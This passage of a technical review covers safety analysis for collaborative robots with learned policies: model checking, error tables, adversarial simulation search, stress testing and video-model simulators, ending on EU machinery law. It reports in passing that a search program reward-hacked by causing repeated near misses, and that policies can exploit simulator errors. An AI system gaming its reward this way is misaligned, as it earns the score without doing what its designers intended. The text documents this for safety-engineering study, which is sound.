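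Adding detail brings the model closer to the real cell but makes it harder to search. If the holder has eight slots, each empty, full or holding a cracked tube, it has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements. If the model records each of the arm's six joints to the nearest ten degrees, the arm has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, positions. Together with the power, the door and the hand, that makes about 10¹⁴ states. A computer that checked a million states per second would need more than three years to check them all. Real tools avoid listing states one by one, but the growth in the number of states still limits them.

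Huck describes a conflict between three goals: a detailed model, an exhaustive search and little computation. Model checkers search exhaustively but usually need a coarse model. A three-dimensional simulation can represent movements and collision forces in detail, but nobody can run it for every possible case.

### Making a coarse model err on the safe side

A coarse model can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. Suppose it divides the bench into a rack zone and a holder zone, and counts a collision whenever the hand and the arm are in the same zone. It will raise a false alarm when they are at opposite ends of the rack, and miss the danger when they are a centimetre apart on either side of the boundary.

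A missed alarm is worse, because an analyst can examine a false alarm more closely but never learns about a missed one. Huck therefore recommends building the model so that it exaggerates the danger:

- Where information is missing, assume the worst. If the model contains no forces, every contact counts as harmful.
- Make the zones that the arm and the person occupy larger than they really are.
- Leave the timing open. If a stop takes some time to work, the checker should also consider the case in which the hand arrives first.

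Under the second recommendation, a tube arm near the boundary counts as occupying both zones, so the integrator has to sort through more false alarms.

Some methods avoid zones. Differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous movement, lets an expert prove a property for every position and speed. For example, an arm that moves at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* travels another *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. If the controller always keeps the arm at least this far from the screen, the arm never hits it, whether it moves at 0.2 or 0.21 metres per second. Huck warns that such proofs are hard to find, need trained experts, and do not work for systems built from black-box components.

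The code for a correct design can also contain mistakes. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) addresses this problem for a safety monitor that watches a robot and a person at work. Rashid wrote the monitor's decision logic in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker, so the proofs apply to executable logic. They show, among other things, that the monitor never lets an unsafe action continue and intervenes no more than necessary. The monitor still depends on its sensor readings.

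### SAFER-HRC

Several researchers in Milan developed the best-known model-checking method for robots that share a workspace with people. Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, in *SAFER-HRC*, build the model from four parts:

- the **operator**, as a set of body parts with limits on how far apart they can be;
- the **robot**, as a set of moving segments;
- the **layout**, as numbered regions and the connections between them;
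- the **task**, as a series of small actions.

Each action has conditions that must hold before, during and after it. In one example, an operator holds a workpiece on a pallet while a robot arm drives screws into it. Before the robot starts, a screw fixing must be ready. While it works, the operator must hold the workpiece, and both the tool and the operator's hands must be at the pallet. The model expresses the actions and their conditions as temporal logic formulas, and the program Zot searches for a sequence of events that breaks a condition.

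Zot found two problems in the design within a few seconds. The operator could lean in to watch the screw go in, and the robot would hit the operator's face when it withdrew. The operator could also let go of the workpiece too early. The researchers added a rule that pauses the robot if any body part other than a hand comes near the pallet. This pause always works in the model, but a real cell needs a sensor that can tell a head from a hand.

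In *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification*, Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues applied the method to a real workplace with two operators and a robot arm on a mobile base. They divided the space into 69 locations and each operator's body into five segments. The first round found 27 different hazards, which occurred 60 times in all. Nearly three quarters were blows from a moving robot, which can happen anywhere along its path and are harder to foresee than crushing at a fixed spot. Unintended behaviour, such as an operator starting a task assigned to the robot, accounted for 45%.

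Each round took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and the researchers estimate that building the model takes several days. Based on their experience, they consider this less work than a thorough manual assessment. No separate team assessed the same workplace by hand, so it is unclear how many of the 27 hazards a manual assessment would have found.

The search covered only blows and crushing, so the same method would not find the tube arm's reacting chemicals unless someone added them to the model. The method also assumes that every safety function works as required. Askarpour and colleagues do not claim to find every hazard, partly because nobody can foresee everything an operator might do. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, a 2020 survey, concludes that a completely realistic model of a person may not be a reasonable goal.

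### Adding probabilities

A model checker can show that an accident is possible, but the integrator also needs to know how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each uncertain event and calculates the chance of reaching a dangerous state.

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, use it to design the safety controller of a welding cell at a British company. An operator and a robot arm share a workbench, and the arm carries parts to a spot welder. A range finder detects anyone who comes close to the welder. The model is a Markov decision process, in which some steps are choices, such as whether to stop the arm, and others happen by chance. One part of it uses these figures:

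- the operator enters while the robot and welder are active with a probability of 10%;
- the range finder fails to detect the operator with a probability of 5%;
- an undetected operator comes to harm with a probability of 20%.

The chance of harm along this path is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. The full model contains many such paths, and the model checker PRISM adds up their probabilities. PRISM can also choose the controller's actions, for example to keep the cell productive or to disturb the operator as little as possible.

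The model grew from 322 states with one hazardous event to about 22,000 with seven, which PRISM processed in less than a minute. The researchers kept the model this small by reducing the operator's position to four places: at the table, at the workbench, in the cell, and at the welding spot.

They then checked how often the cell would return to a safe state without an accident after the controller had sensed a hazard. When PRISM optimized for low effort and little disturbance, the rate was 100% in six of the seven versions of the model. When it optimized for productivity, the rate in the largest version averaged 72%, and an accident was certain from some states.

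The 100% is weaker than it sounds because it covers only hazards that the controller has sensed, which leaves out cases in which the range finder misses the operator. PRISM also chose some of the operator's actions, and Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that the controller is safe only relative to those choices. A real operator might act differently. The probabilities were "best guesses" because the researchers could not collect data from the factory.

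### Letting the opaque part do anything

These models describe a robot's work as a list of actions with known conditions. An engineer can write such a list for a programmed arm, but not for the tube arm's policy or detector, so the model has to represent those two components another way.

The simplest substitute for the policy is a free choice among all the commands in the model at every step, and the checker tries each one. Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues later modelled the operator similarly, as a person who can behave in many ways instead of following one script. For a learned component, the free choice automates the worst-case analysis of the tube cell, and a proof of safety likewise stays valid if the supplier retrains the policy.

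A Markov decision process can represent the policy's actions as free choices and hardware failures as random events. A model checker then calculates the highest probability of harm over everything the policy could do. If the door lock fails once in a million openings and nothing else protects the hand, the highest probability is one in a million per opening, because the worst possible policy always hits the hand when the lock fails.

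The disadvantage is the number of false alarms. A modelled policy that can do anything can break every tube on the bench, although the real one may never do so. The integrator can remove a choice only with good evidence that the policy never makes it, such as a formal proof that the speed it commands stays below a limit. The policy can also choose only from commands that someone put in the model. If the modelled gripper can only be "open" or "closed", no sequence of commands in the model will crush a tube, even if the real gripper could.

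### A table of measured errors

A learned detector makes some errors much more often than others. Its supplier or the integrator can test it on pictures with known answers and record how often it gives each answer for each true state. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The researchers divided the aircraft's possible distances from the centre line into five bands and tested the network on 11,108 images. It reported the correct band in 62% of them, but the results varied widely from band to band:

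| True band | Images | Correct band reported | Most common wrong band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,084 | 84% | Band 2, 15% |
| 1 | 2,693 | 37% | Band 0, 63% |
| 2 | 3,304 | 66% | Band 0, 34% |
| 3 | 398 | 25% | Band 0, 38% |
| 4 | 629 | 36% | Band 2, 40% |

The overall accuracy does not show whether the aircraft will leave the taxiway, because the controller receives a new estimate at every step and may correct an earlier mistake or repeat it until it is too late to recover. The analyst therefore builds a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. The table gives the probability of each estimate, the controller's program determines the steering command for that estimate, and the equations of motion give the aircraft's next position. Repeating this calculation gives the probability of leaving the taxiway within a certain time.

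*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) describes a general form of system-level analysis for requirements about the order of events, such as "always stop before reaching a pedestrian". The analysis assumes that the controller treats the network's output as true.

This method needs no access to the network's internals, but it needs enough test images for every state. TaxiNet's rarest band had only a tenth as many images as its most common one. The researchers also tried a check that rejects doubtful images. It accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, but raised the share of correct answers in band 3 only from 25% to 30%.

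One table is not enough if errors depend on the light or the weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore makes a separate table and Markov chain for each environmental condition. The tube arm could have one table for lamplight and another for low sun. The number of tables grows quickly when conditions combine, and some conditions vary continuously. In *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021) propose including brightness and the speeds of the person and the robot in the risk model. They consider it impractical to check every combination and suggest searching for the dangerous ones, but report no results.

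A table of error rates can also go out of date. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan et al. (2025) update the table during operation for a network that predicts whether a robot will collide. PRISM then recalculates the controller's settings from the new error rates. This helps only if there is a way to check, independently of the network, which of its recent predictions were correct.

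### When errors repeat

Each new estimate in the Markov chain is an independent draw from the table, although successive pictures of the same scene are often not independent.

Suppose the tube detector reports a full slot as empty in one picture out of 1,000, and one slot in ten is still full when the arm arrives. The arm would push a tube into a full slot in 0.1 × 0.001 = 1 of every 10,000 placements. To reduce the risk, the integrator has the arm take three pictures and place the tube only if all three show an empty slot. In the chain, the probability falls to

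0.1 × 0.001³ = 10⁻¹⁰.

At 1,000 tubes a day, that is one mistake in about 27,000 years. But if glare hides the tube in the first picture, it will probably hide it in the next two as well. If the errors always repeat, the arm still makes a mistake every ten days despite the extra pictures.

An analyst can avoid this problem by sampling the error once per tube instead of once per picture. The extra pictures then do not lower the chance of error in the chain. To include some benefit from them, the integrator would have to measure how often an error persists across pictures, preferably with a second camera at a different angle.

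### A profile of logged behaviour

A table of errors suits a detector, whose answers are right or wrong. It is harder to make one for a policy, because many different movements can carry a tube successfully. Grimmeisen and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, propose recording what the policy does and building the risk model from the recording. Their method has five steps:

1. **Log the movements.** The policy runs in a simulator, and a program records the position and speed of every joint.
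2. **Detect the skills.** A neural network divides the recording into skills such as "move", "pick", "carry" and "place".
3. **Build a profile.** A set of rules lists the order of the skills, how long each one took, and which parts of the robot were active.
4. **Generate the risk model.** The program makes a fault tree for each skill, with an "or" over the active parts and an "and" over parts that back each other up. A Markov chain then connects the skills in order. From each skill, the robot either continues to the next one or enters a failure state, and after the last skill it reaches a state called "done".
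5. **Solve it.** A program called OpenPRA calculates the fault trees first, puts the results into the chain, and then solves the chain.

Experts still have to supply the parts' failure probabilities and identify which parts back each other up. The method doesn't use the policy's internals, so it works for any policy that runs on ROS, a widely used set of robot software. If the supplier retrains the policy, the integrator can record it again and get a new risk model automatically. The article describes a concept and contains no measured results.

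### The calculation for the test-tube arm

As a small example, suppose the controller and each of the six joints fail once in 100,000 hours, the camera once in 50,000 and the gripper once in 20,000. These made-up figures include every failure that interrupts the work, dangerous or not. Suppose also that the arm uses the camera in every skill except "carry", and the gripper in every skill except "move".

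For "move", the failure rate of the active parts is

(6 × 1 + 1 + 2) × 10⁻⁵ = 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The skill takes four seconds, so the probability of a failure is 9 × 10⁻⁵ × 4 ÷ 3,600 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The other skills work the same way:

| Skill | Active parts | Failures per hour | Duration | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Joints, controller, camera | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 seconds | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
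| Pick | Joints, controller, camera, gripper | 14 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 seconds | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Carry | Joints, controller, gripper | 12 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 seconds | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Place | Joints, controller, camera, gripper | 14 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 seconds | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

To reach "done", the arm has to complete all four skills. Because the failure probabilities are so small, the chance that at least one skill fails is almost exactly their sum, about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ per tube. That is about one failure in two million tubes, or one every five and a half years at 1,000 tubes a day.

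The model also shows where a backup would help. A second camera would almost eliminate the camera's share of the total, since both cameras would have to fail during the same skill, which is very unlikely. But the total would fall by only a tenth, because the joints and the gripper account for most of it.

### Mistakes that the hardware figure leaves out

The calculation leaves out bad grips. If the tube detector just meets its target of one serious error in 10,000 reports, and the arm needs one report per tube, the detector alone causes a bad grip every ten days on average, about 200 times as often as the hardware fails. An integrator who took five and a half years as the whole robot's average time between failures would greatly overestimate its reliability.

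The profile does not distinguish an arm that holds a tube by the rim from one that holds it properly. Both use the same joints for the same number of seconds, so both get the same result. In this simple version, a policy that moved twice as fast would look safer, because each part would have half as long to fail. Grimmeisen and colleagues allow failure rates to depend on speed and load, which would account for the extra wear but not for the faster arm hitting a technician's hand harder.

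The skill detector could hide other mistakes. It learns from recordings of normal skills, so it might label an unexpected swing towards the door as "carry". It also has an error rate of its own.

Grimmeisen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "primarily addresses classical hardware failure". The model is still useful for planning maintenance or deciding which part to duplicate. An integrator could also add "bad grip" to the fault tree for "pick", with the measured error rate of 1 in 10,000. The failure probability would rise to about 1.005 × 10⁻⁴ per tube, with hardware accounting for half a percent. The accuracy of this figure would then depend almost entirely on how well the test pictures match the tubes in the laboratory.

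Morozov, one of the Stuttgart researchers, has since worked on a different method, described in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to make hazard analysis for shared workspaces more objective and less dependent on experts. For the software side of the original concept, Grimmeisen and colleagues planned to have language models suggest ways the robot could fail, then use reinforcement learning to find the events that lead to each failure, including injected faults such as a flipped bit in memory or noise in a signal. To find the bad grip on a tinted tube in low sun, the search would also have to vary the tubes and the light.

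## Searching for hazards in simulation

A computer can search for accidents, such as a bad grip, by simulating the robot and the people around it. The analyst supplies a starting situation, a list of possible next events, and a rule for recognizing an unsafe state. The computer then tries sequences of events until one ends in an unsafe state. Huck treats hazard analysis as this kind of search, varying the person's actions while the robot reacts as programmed.

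In Huck's simplest example, a person walks across a grid towards a robot. The robot stops when someone enters a marked zone around it, but stopping takes as long as two of the person's steps. If the person walks straight towards the robot, they spend two steps in the zone, so the robot stops in time. But a person who comes round the side spends only one step in the zone and reaches the robot while it is still moving.

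The search doesn't depend on how the robot works inside. The simulator must be able to run a copy of the robot's software, but this can be compiled code or a trained network. Huck considers a search the only practical option when the analyst knows too little about such a component to reason about it.

Searching for hazards in simulation is difficult because a worker's actions can occur in so many sequences. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) give their simulated worker six ways to walk or stand and six upper-body postures, which makes 36 combined actions. Each run consists of eight actions of 0.2 seconds each, so there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences for 1.6 seconds of work. Simulating them all in real time would take about 143,000 years.

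### The virtual human

Huck and colleagues left arm movements off the list of actions because including them would have multiplied the number of sequences. Instead, whenever the robot is close, the program tries different positions of the worker's shoulder and elbow and checks whether the arm could touch the robot without passing through a fence. The simulated worker can therefore reach round a barrier.

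A state counts as unsafe if the worker touches the robot while it is moving fast enough to exceed a force limit. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. They vary by body part, so a contact that is acceptable on the hand may be unacceptable on the face.

The program chooses the worker's actions by Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing software. It builds a tree in which each branch is an action, and repeats four steps:

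1. Reset the simulator to the starting situation.
2. Follow the tree. At each point, either try a new action or repeat an earlier one, favouring actions that led to dangerous runs but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a point it has not visited before, choose the remaining actions at random.
4. Score the run and update the value of every action in the tree that led to it.

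A run that ends in an unsafe state earns a fixed reward. If the program only had this reward, it would search blindly until the first accident, so it also gives every other run a danger score:

- If the worker touches the robot, the score is the estimated force divided by the limit for that part of the body.
- If they are within 1.5 metres of each other, the program calculates the same ratio for an imagined collision and multiplies it by e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance in metres. The result cannot exceed 1.
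- If they are farther apart, or a barrier fully separates them, the score is 0.01.

The penalty for a run without an unsafe state is 1 divided by this score. Suppose a blow from the robot would reach 80% of the limit. A worker who stays far away gets a penalty of 100, one who comes within half a metre gets about 2.1, and one who touches the robot gets 1.25. All three runs are safe by the rule, but the program can use the third as a starting point in its search for an unsafe run.

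### Six workplaces with planted flaws

To test the method, people who had not helped develop it designed six simulated workplaces, each with one deliberate safety flaw. Huck and colleagues compared the guided search with one that picked every action at random. They tried each search ten times on each workplace, with up to 320 runs per attempt.

| Planted flaw | Random search: average runs needed | Guided search: average runs needed | Attempts that missed the flaw (random / guided) |
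|---|---|---|---|
| An opening in the barrier is too close to the robot's path | 37.4 | 16.3 | 0 / 0 |
| A sensor mat covers the front of the cell but not the sides | 203.4 | 131.6 | 4 / 1 |
| The reduced speed is safe for the arms and body but not the head | 115.8 | 83.1 | 1 / 0 |
| The robot sticks out too far to stop in time when someone passes the light curtain | 28.5 | 14.9 | 0 / 0 |
| A worker can enter one robot's scanner zone and reach the robot next to it | 174.3 | 69.4 | 2 / 0 |
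| The speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 71.1 | 24.6 | 0 / 0 |

Random search missed the flaw in seven of 60 attempts and guided search in one. That difference is weak evidence, since two equally good searches would differ at least this much by chance about 6% of the time. The speed results are more convincing, because guided search needed between 28% and 65% fewer runs in each of the six workplaces.

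Random search did much better than the figure of 2.8 trillion would suggest, because many different movements lead to the same collision. At the light curtain, roughly one random sequence in 28 led to a collision. Random search missed the hazard at the sensor mat in four of ten attempts, but even that corresponds to about one dangerous sequence in 350. The experiment does not show how well either search would find a flaw that only one sequence in a million reveals.

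Guided search missed the sensor-mat flaw once. On the right side of the cell, the worker could touch the robot only near its base, where it moved too slowly to exceed the limit. This contact still had a high danger score, so the search kept returning to it and never found the more forceful collision on the left.

### When the score misleads the search

Huck found another problem with the danger score in a test of a mobile robot on a factory floor. The robot's controller predicted where people would walk and steered around them, and laser scanners at the front and back triggered an emergency stop. The simulator ran the controller as a black box. The search found that the simulated worker could wait for the robot to pass and then step into the gap between the two scanner zones, which was a real weakness.

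In one version of the test, the program added up the danger scores over the whole run. Because a collision ended the run and stopped the scoring, the simulated worker learned to cause one near miss after another. This is reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The behaviour almost disappeared when only the most dangerous moment of each run counted towards the score.

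Guided search can also do worse than random search when accidents are easy to cause. Huck tested both on a task from a German car plant, where a worker and a robot assemble a gearbox together. The program allowed only realistic sequences of actions, so the worker could not put down a part before picking it up. Without safeguards, guided search found fewer dangerous sequences than random search and tended to repeat those it had already found. With a light curtain in front of the robot, guided search found more. Huck then varied the curtain's response time, and the advantage of guided search grew as the robot stopped faster and accidents became rarer.

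### Searching a coarse model first

Since a detailed simulation is too slow to search completely and a coarse model leaves things out, Huck also combined the two. First, a program uses a coarse model of the worker, the robot and the safety rule to list every sequence of events that could end in a collision. Then a detailed simulator replays the worker's part of each sequence with different walking speeds and hand positions. The robot's reactions come from its own simulated program, so they can differ from those in the coarse model.

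Huck tested this method on the two gearbox workplaces and on a workstation with a laser scanner.

| Workplace | Possible sequences of worker actions | Listed by the coarse model | Confirmed in the simulator | Found only by direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation with laser scanner | 17,441 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Gearbox assembly, no safeguards | 366 | 83 | 45 | 11 |
| Gearbox assembly, light curtain | 366 | 83 | 13 | 0 |

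The two-level method found more dangerous sequences on average than random or guided search in all three workplaces, with each method limited to 500 simulated runs per test. But it requires building a second model, and it raised many false alarms at the light curtain because the coarse model did not specify the timing.

The last column shows the cases in which direct search did better. In one, the worker reached for a part and pressed the robot's start button with an elbow. The coarse model treated pressing the button as a separate, deliberate action, so it did not include this accident. Direct search could find it because the simulator included the arm's shape and the button's position.

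Huck and colleagues also expect direct search to be more suitable for systems with a neural network, since an engineer may not understand such a system's behaviour well enough to write a coarse model. They mention neural networks only as a future use, and none of these experiments tested a learned robot controller.

The experiments assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human actions. This suits a programmed arm, but many learned policies use random numbers to choose their movements, so a sequence that ends safely once could end in a collision the next time. The simulated people are also crude, and the force estimate ignores the direction of movement, so a robot moving away from the worker can count as dangerous. Someone therefore has to replay every hazard the search reports and decide whether it could really happen.

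All the unsafe states in these tests were collisions. In the tube cell, the same search could find a way to reach round the screen, but like SAFER-HRC, it would miss the reacting chemicals.

### Adaptive stress testing

Huck's search gives the same reward for an everyday movement as for one that nobody would make. Huck adapted the tree search from *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), which instead looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out that some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any self-driving software to prevent a crash.

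The method needs a probability for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. At every step, the program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward, which is more negative for rarer disturbances. A run that ends in failure also earns a fixed reward, and any other run receives a penalty based on how far it was from failing. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the run with the highest total reward is the most probable path to a failure.

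Suppose the tube arm can come to grip a tube badly in two ways. In the first, the technician moves the rack by 10 centimetres, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the second, three smaller disturbances happen in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The first path scores ln(0.001) ≈ −6.9 and the second scores 3 × ln(0.05) ≈ −9.0. The search ranks the first path higher because it is eight times as likely.

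Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. They received the system as compiled software and could not read or set its internal state, but they could choose the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. A learned policy that uses random numbers could be tested the same way if the simulator controls the policy's seeds.

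They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side to find situations in which only the new system failed. An integrator could use this method to check a supplier's update to the tube arm's policy, by searching for bad grips that only the updated version makes.

In simulated tests of an autonomous vehicle, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning identified failures that were more likely to occur than those from tree search, and with less effort. It leaves more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to future work.

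The probability of the most likely path to a failure is not the failure rate. If that path has a probability of one in a million, thousands of slightly less likely paths may make failure far more common in total. The ranking also depends on the probabilities the analyst entered. The method is still more thorough than testing a few conditions chosen in advance, as in the drone study, because the program uses each run to help choose the next condition.

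### Editing the camera image

A policy that works from camera images may behave differently in simulation than on the real robot unless the simulated images are realistic, and building a simulator that realistic can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this work by editing real camera images and predicting how often the policy will fail under the changed conditions.

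Their method has four steps:

1. Take images from the start of normal runs.
2. Have an image-editing model change one thing, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. A second model checks the results and picks the best of four versions.
3. Feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal signals are from those for its training images.
4. Count the images whose distance exceeds a threshold, and use their share as the predicted failure rate.

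The threshold is set so that the share of normal images exceeding it roughly matches the policy's normal failure rate. If the policy normally succeeds in 65% of runs, about 35% of normal images should exceed the threshold. If 90% of the images with a raised table exceed it, the predicted success rate with a raised table is 10%.

The researchers tested two policies for grasping objects under 12 changed conditions, with more than 500 trials on a real robot. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of this error comes from the measured rates, which are based on only about 20 real trials per condition. The predictions also ranked the conditions fairly well. For example, they correctly indicated that changing the height of the table would lower one policy's success rate much more than having a person stand nearby. In the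 real trials, a height change of a few centimetres cut that policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

This result would be hard to guess, so the method can help analysts choose which conditions to test on the real robot. But it needs access to the policy's internal signals, which a supplier may not provide. It also cannot detect the effect of changes that a camera can't see, such as a heavier object that looks the same. And because it uses only the first image of each run, it can predict that the policy will fail but not what the arm will do.

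### Video models as simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, can show the arm's movements. This network takes a camera image and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to these images with new movements, and the cycle repeats. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built such a simulator at Google DeepMind by further training the company's video model, Veo 2, on recordings of robots.

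They also used it to look for dangerous behaviour. A language model helped create scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and the researchers ran a policy in them. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. This is direct evidence that a learned simulator can reveal a hazard before anyone gets hurt. The study gives examples but no rates, so it is unclear how many predicted dangers were false alarms or how many real ones the simulator missed.

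Most studies instead measure how well predicted success rates match the true ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies in 90 sessions each. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares four policies on three tasks that use two arms, with a conventional simulator rather than a real robot as the reference.

| Study | What it predicts | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Two policies under 12 changed conditions | Real robot | Average error of 10 and 19 percentage points; rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 |
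| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy under different kinds of change | Real robot | Correlation of 0.86; predicted success rates too low |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies | Real robot | Correlation of 0.983 |
| *DreamTrue* | Four policies in 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | Conventional simulator | Average error of 7.1 percentage points; rank correlation of 0.94 |

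Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies really succeed in 30%, 60% and 90% of runs and a simulator predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is 1. An integrator could use this simulator to choose the best policy, but would badly misjudge how often that policy fails. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds such predictions useful for ranking policies, although they do not always match real success rates.

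The highest correlation in the table also comes from an easier test. The simulator in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* received the first image and the policy's sequence of movements, so the policy never had to react to a generated image, and small errors in those images could not affect its movements.

Learned simulators are least reliable when the robot touches something. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that its simulator reproduced the movements of robot arms accurately but the objects the arms handled less accurately. *RoboWorld* (2026) also reports errors mainly during contact. In the Google DeepMind simulator, an object sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another one. These errors would affect a simulation of the tube arm at the most important moment, when the gripper closes on a tube.

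Some errors make a policy look safer than it is. *DreamTrue* reports that earlier simulators often showed a successful grasp when the real one had failed. According to a line fitted to their results, a policy that never succeeded would get a success rate of about 9%. The paper's new simulator reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed most of this bias. The program that judges the videos can make the same mistake. In *RoboWorld*, the language model GPT-4o gave high scores to some runs in which the scene had barely changed.

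Good agreement in one test may not carry over to the next policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give wrong results for one that gets into new situations. The risk is greater if the supplier trained the policy in the same simulator, since training can reward movements that succeed only because of the simulator's errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a policy can exploit such errors.

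### Predicting how a policy fails

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses agreement on success rates as its main measure of a learned simulator. A hazard analysis needs more detail, because two failures can have very different consequences. For the tube arm, a success rate would count a dropped tube and a crushed finger each as one failed run.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven learned simulators reproduce the way policies fail, comparing them with the conventional simulators LIBERO and RoboTwin and with a real Unitree G1 robot. RoboTwin supplied 5,000 of the reference runs, covering 20 two-armed tasks and five policies.

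They first sorted the failures into planning errors, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. On RoboTwin, the simulators' predicted frequencies for these errors were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. In one example, the robot in the reference run dropped a cloth it was supposed to put in a basket, but the robot in the learned simulator tried to pick up the basket. An engineer who saw only the learned simulator's run would try to fix a planning error, although the failure in the reference run was an execution error.

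The simulators, including the one that best predicted overall success rates, were also poor at predicting the stage of a task at which each policy would fail.

The third test is the most important for setting safe operating limits. The researchers chose pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply, for example because an object had moved slightly. In 95.2% of the RoboTwin comparisons, the learned simulator showed a smaller change than the reference. An integrator who used such a simulator to find how far the tube rack can move before the arm starts to fail would probably set the limit too high.

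### What an empty search shows

One unsafe run is enough to show that the simulated robot can cause harm. A search that finds no unsafe runs is much harder to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues note, methods that look for failures generally cannot prove that there are none.

If 320 random runs produce no accident, the 3/*n* rule lets the integrator be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of random sequences end in an accident. This does not bound the chance of an accident at work, because a technician does not move at random. The rule does not apply to a guided search, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones.

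The search's record on planted flaws is more helpful. Suppose the integrator thinks there is a 30% chance that the tube cell has a layout flaw like those in Huck's six workplaces. Guided search missed such flaws in one attempt out of 60. If it finds nothing, the chance that the cell has a flaw falls to

(0.3 × 1/60) / (0.3 × 1/60 + 0.7) ≈ 0.7%.

If the flaw is as hard to find as the sensor mat flaw, which guided search missed in one attempt out of ten, the chance falls only to about 4%. If the simulator cannot represent the hazard at all, as with reacting chemicals, the search would find nothing whether or not the hazard exists, so the chance stays at 30%.

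The length of the runs also matters. In a 1.6-second run, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2.6 metres, so a search that starts with the technician at the far end of the laboratory could end before anyone reaches the cell.

For a learned policy, the integrator would need a similar miss rate, which the studies of edited images and video models do not provide. The integrator could estimate it by collecting dangerous situations that the real arm is known to handle badly, such as a tinted tube in low sun, and counting how many the search misses when it is not given them in advance.

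## What the law requires makers to foresee

No method of analysis finds every hazard, so the law needs a rule for which ones a maker should have found before selling a robot. In the European Union, that rule depends largely on the word "foreseeable". The main text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

The regulation covers factory arms, mobile robots and humanoids. Cars fall under vehicle approval law instead, and drones fall under aviation law where that law covers the same requirements. The regulation also excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in a laboratory, but the tube arm is covered because it does routine work in a permanent cell. The manufacturer's duties fall on the integrator, or on the laboratory if it assembled the cell itself, since a firm that builds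 a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

### What "foreseeable" applies to

The regulation turns the five actions of ISO 12100 into a legal duty. It then requires the maker to look ahead in several ways:

| What the maker has to foresee | Test in the regulation | Example from the tube cell |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | It may result from "readily predictable human behaviour" | Technician reaches round the screen to straighten a tube |
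| Mistakes during operation | Reasonably foreseeable | Technician puts the rack back 10 centimetres to the left |
| Abnormal situations | Foreseeable | Lamp above the bench fails |
| Attacks | Reasonably foreseeable | Someone replaces the policy over the network |
| Software updates | Foreseen at the time of sale | Supplier retrains the policy every month |
| Learning in service | Foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour | Policy is meant to become faster with practice |

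The row on updates comes from the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals impose no duties of their own.

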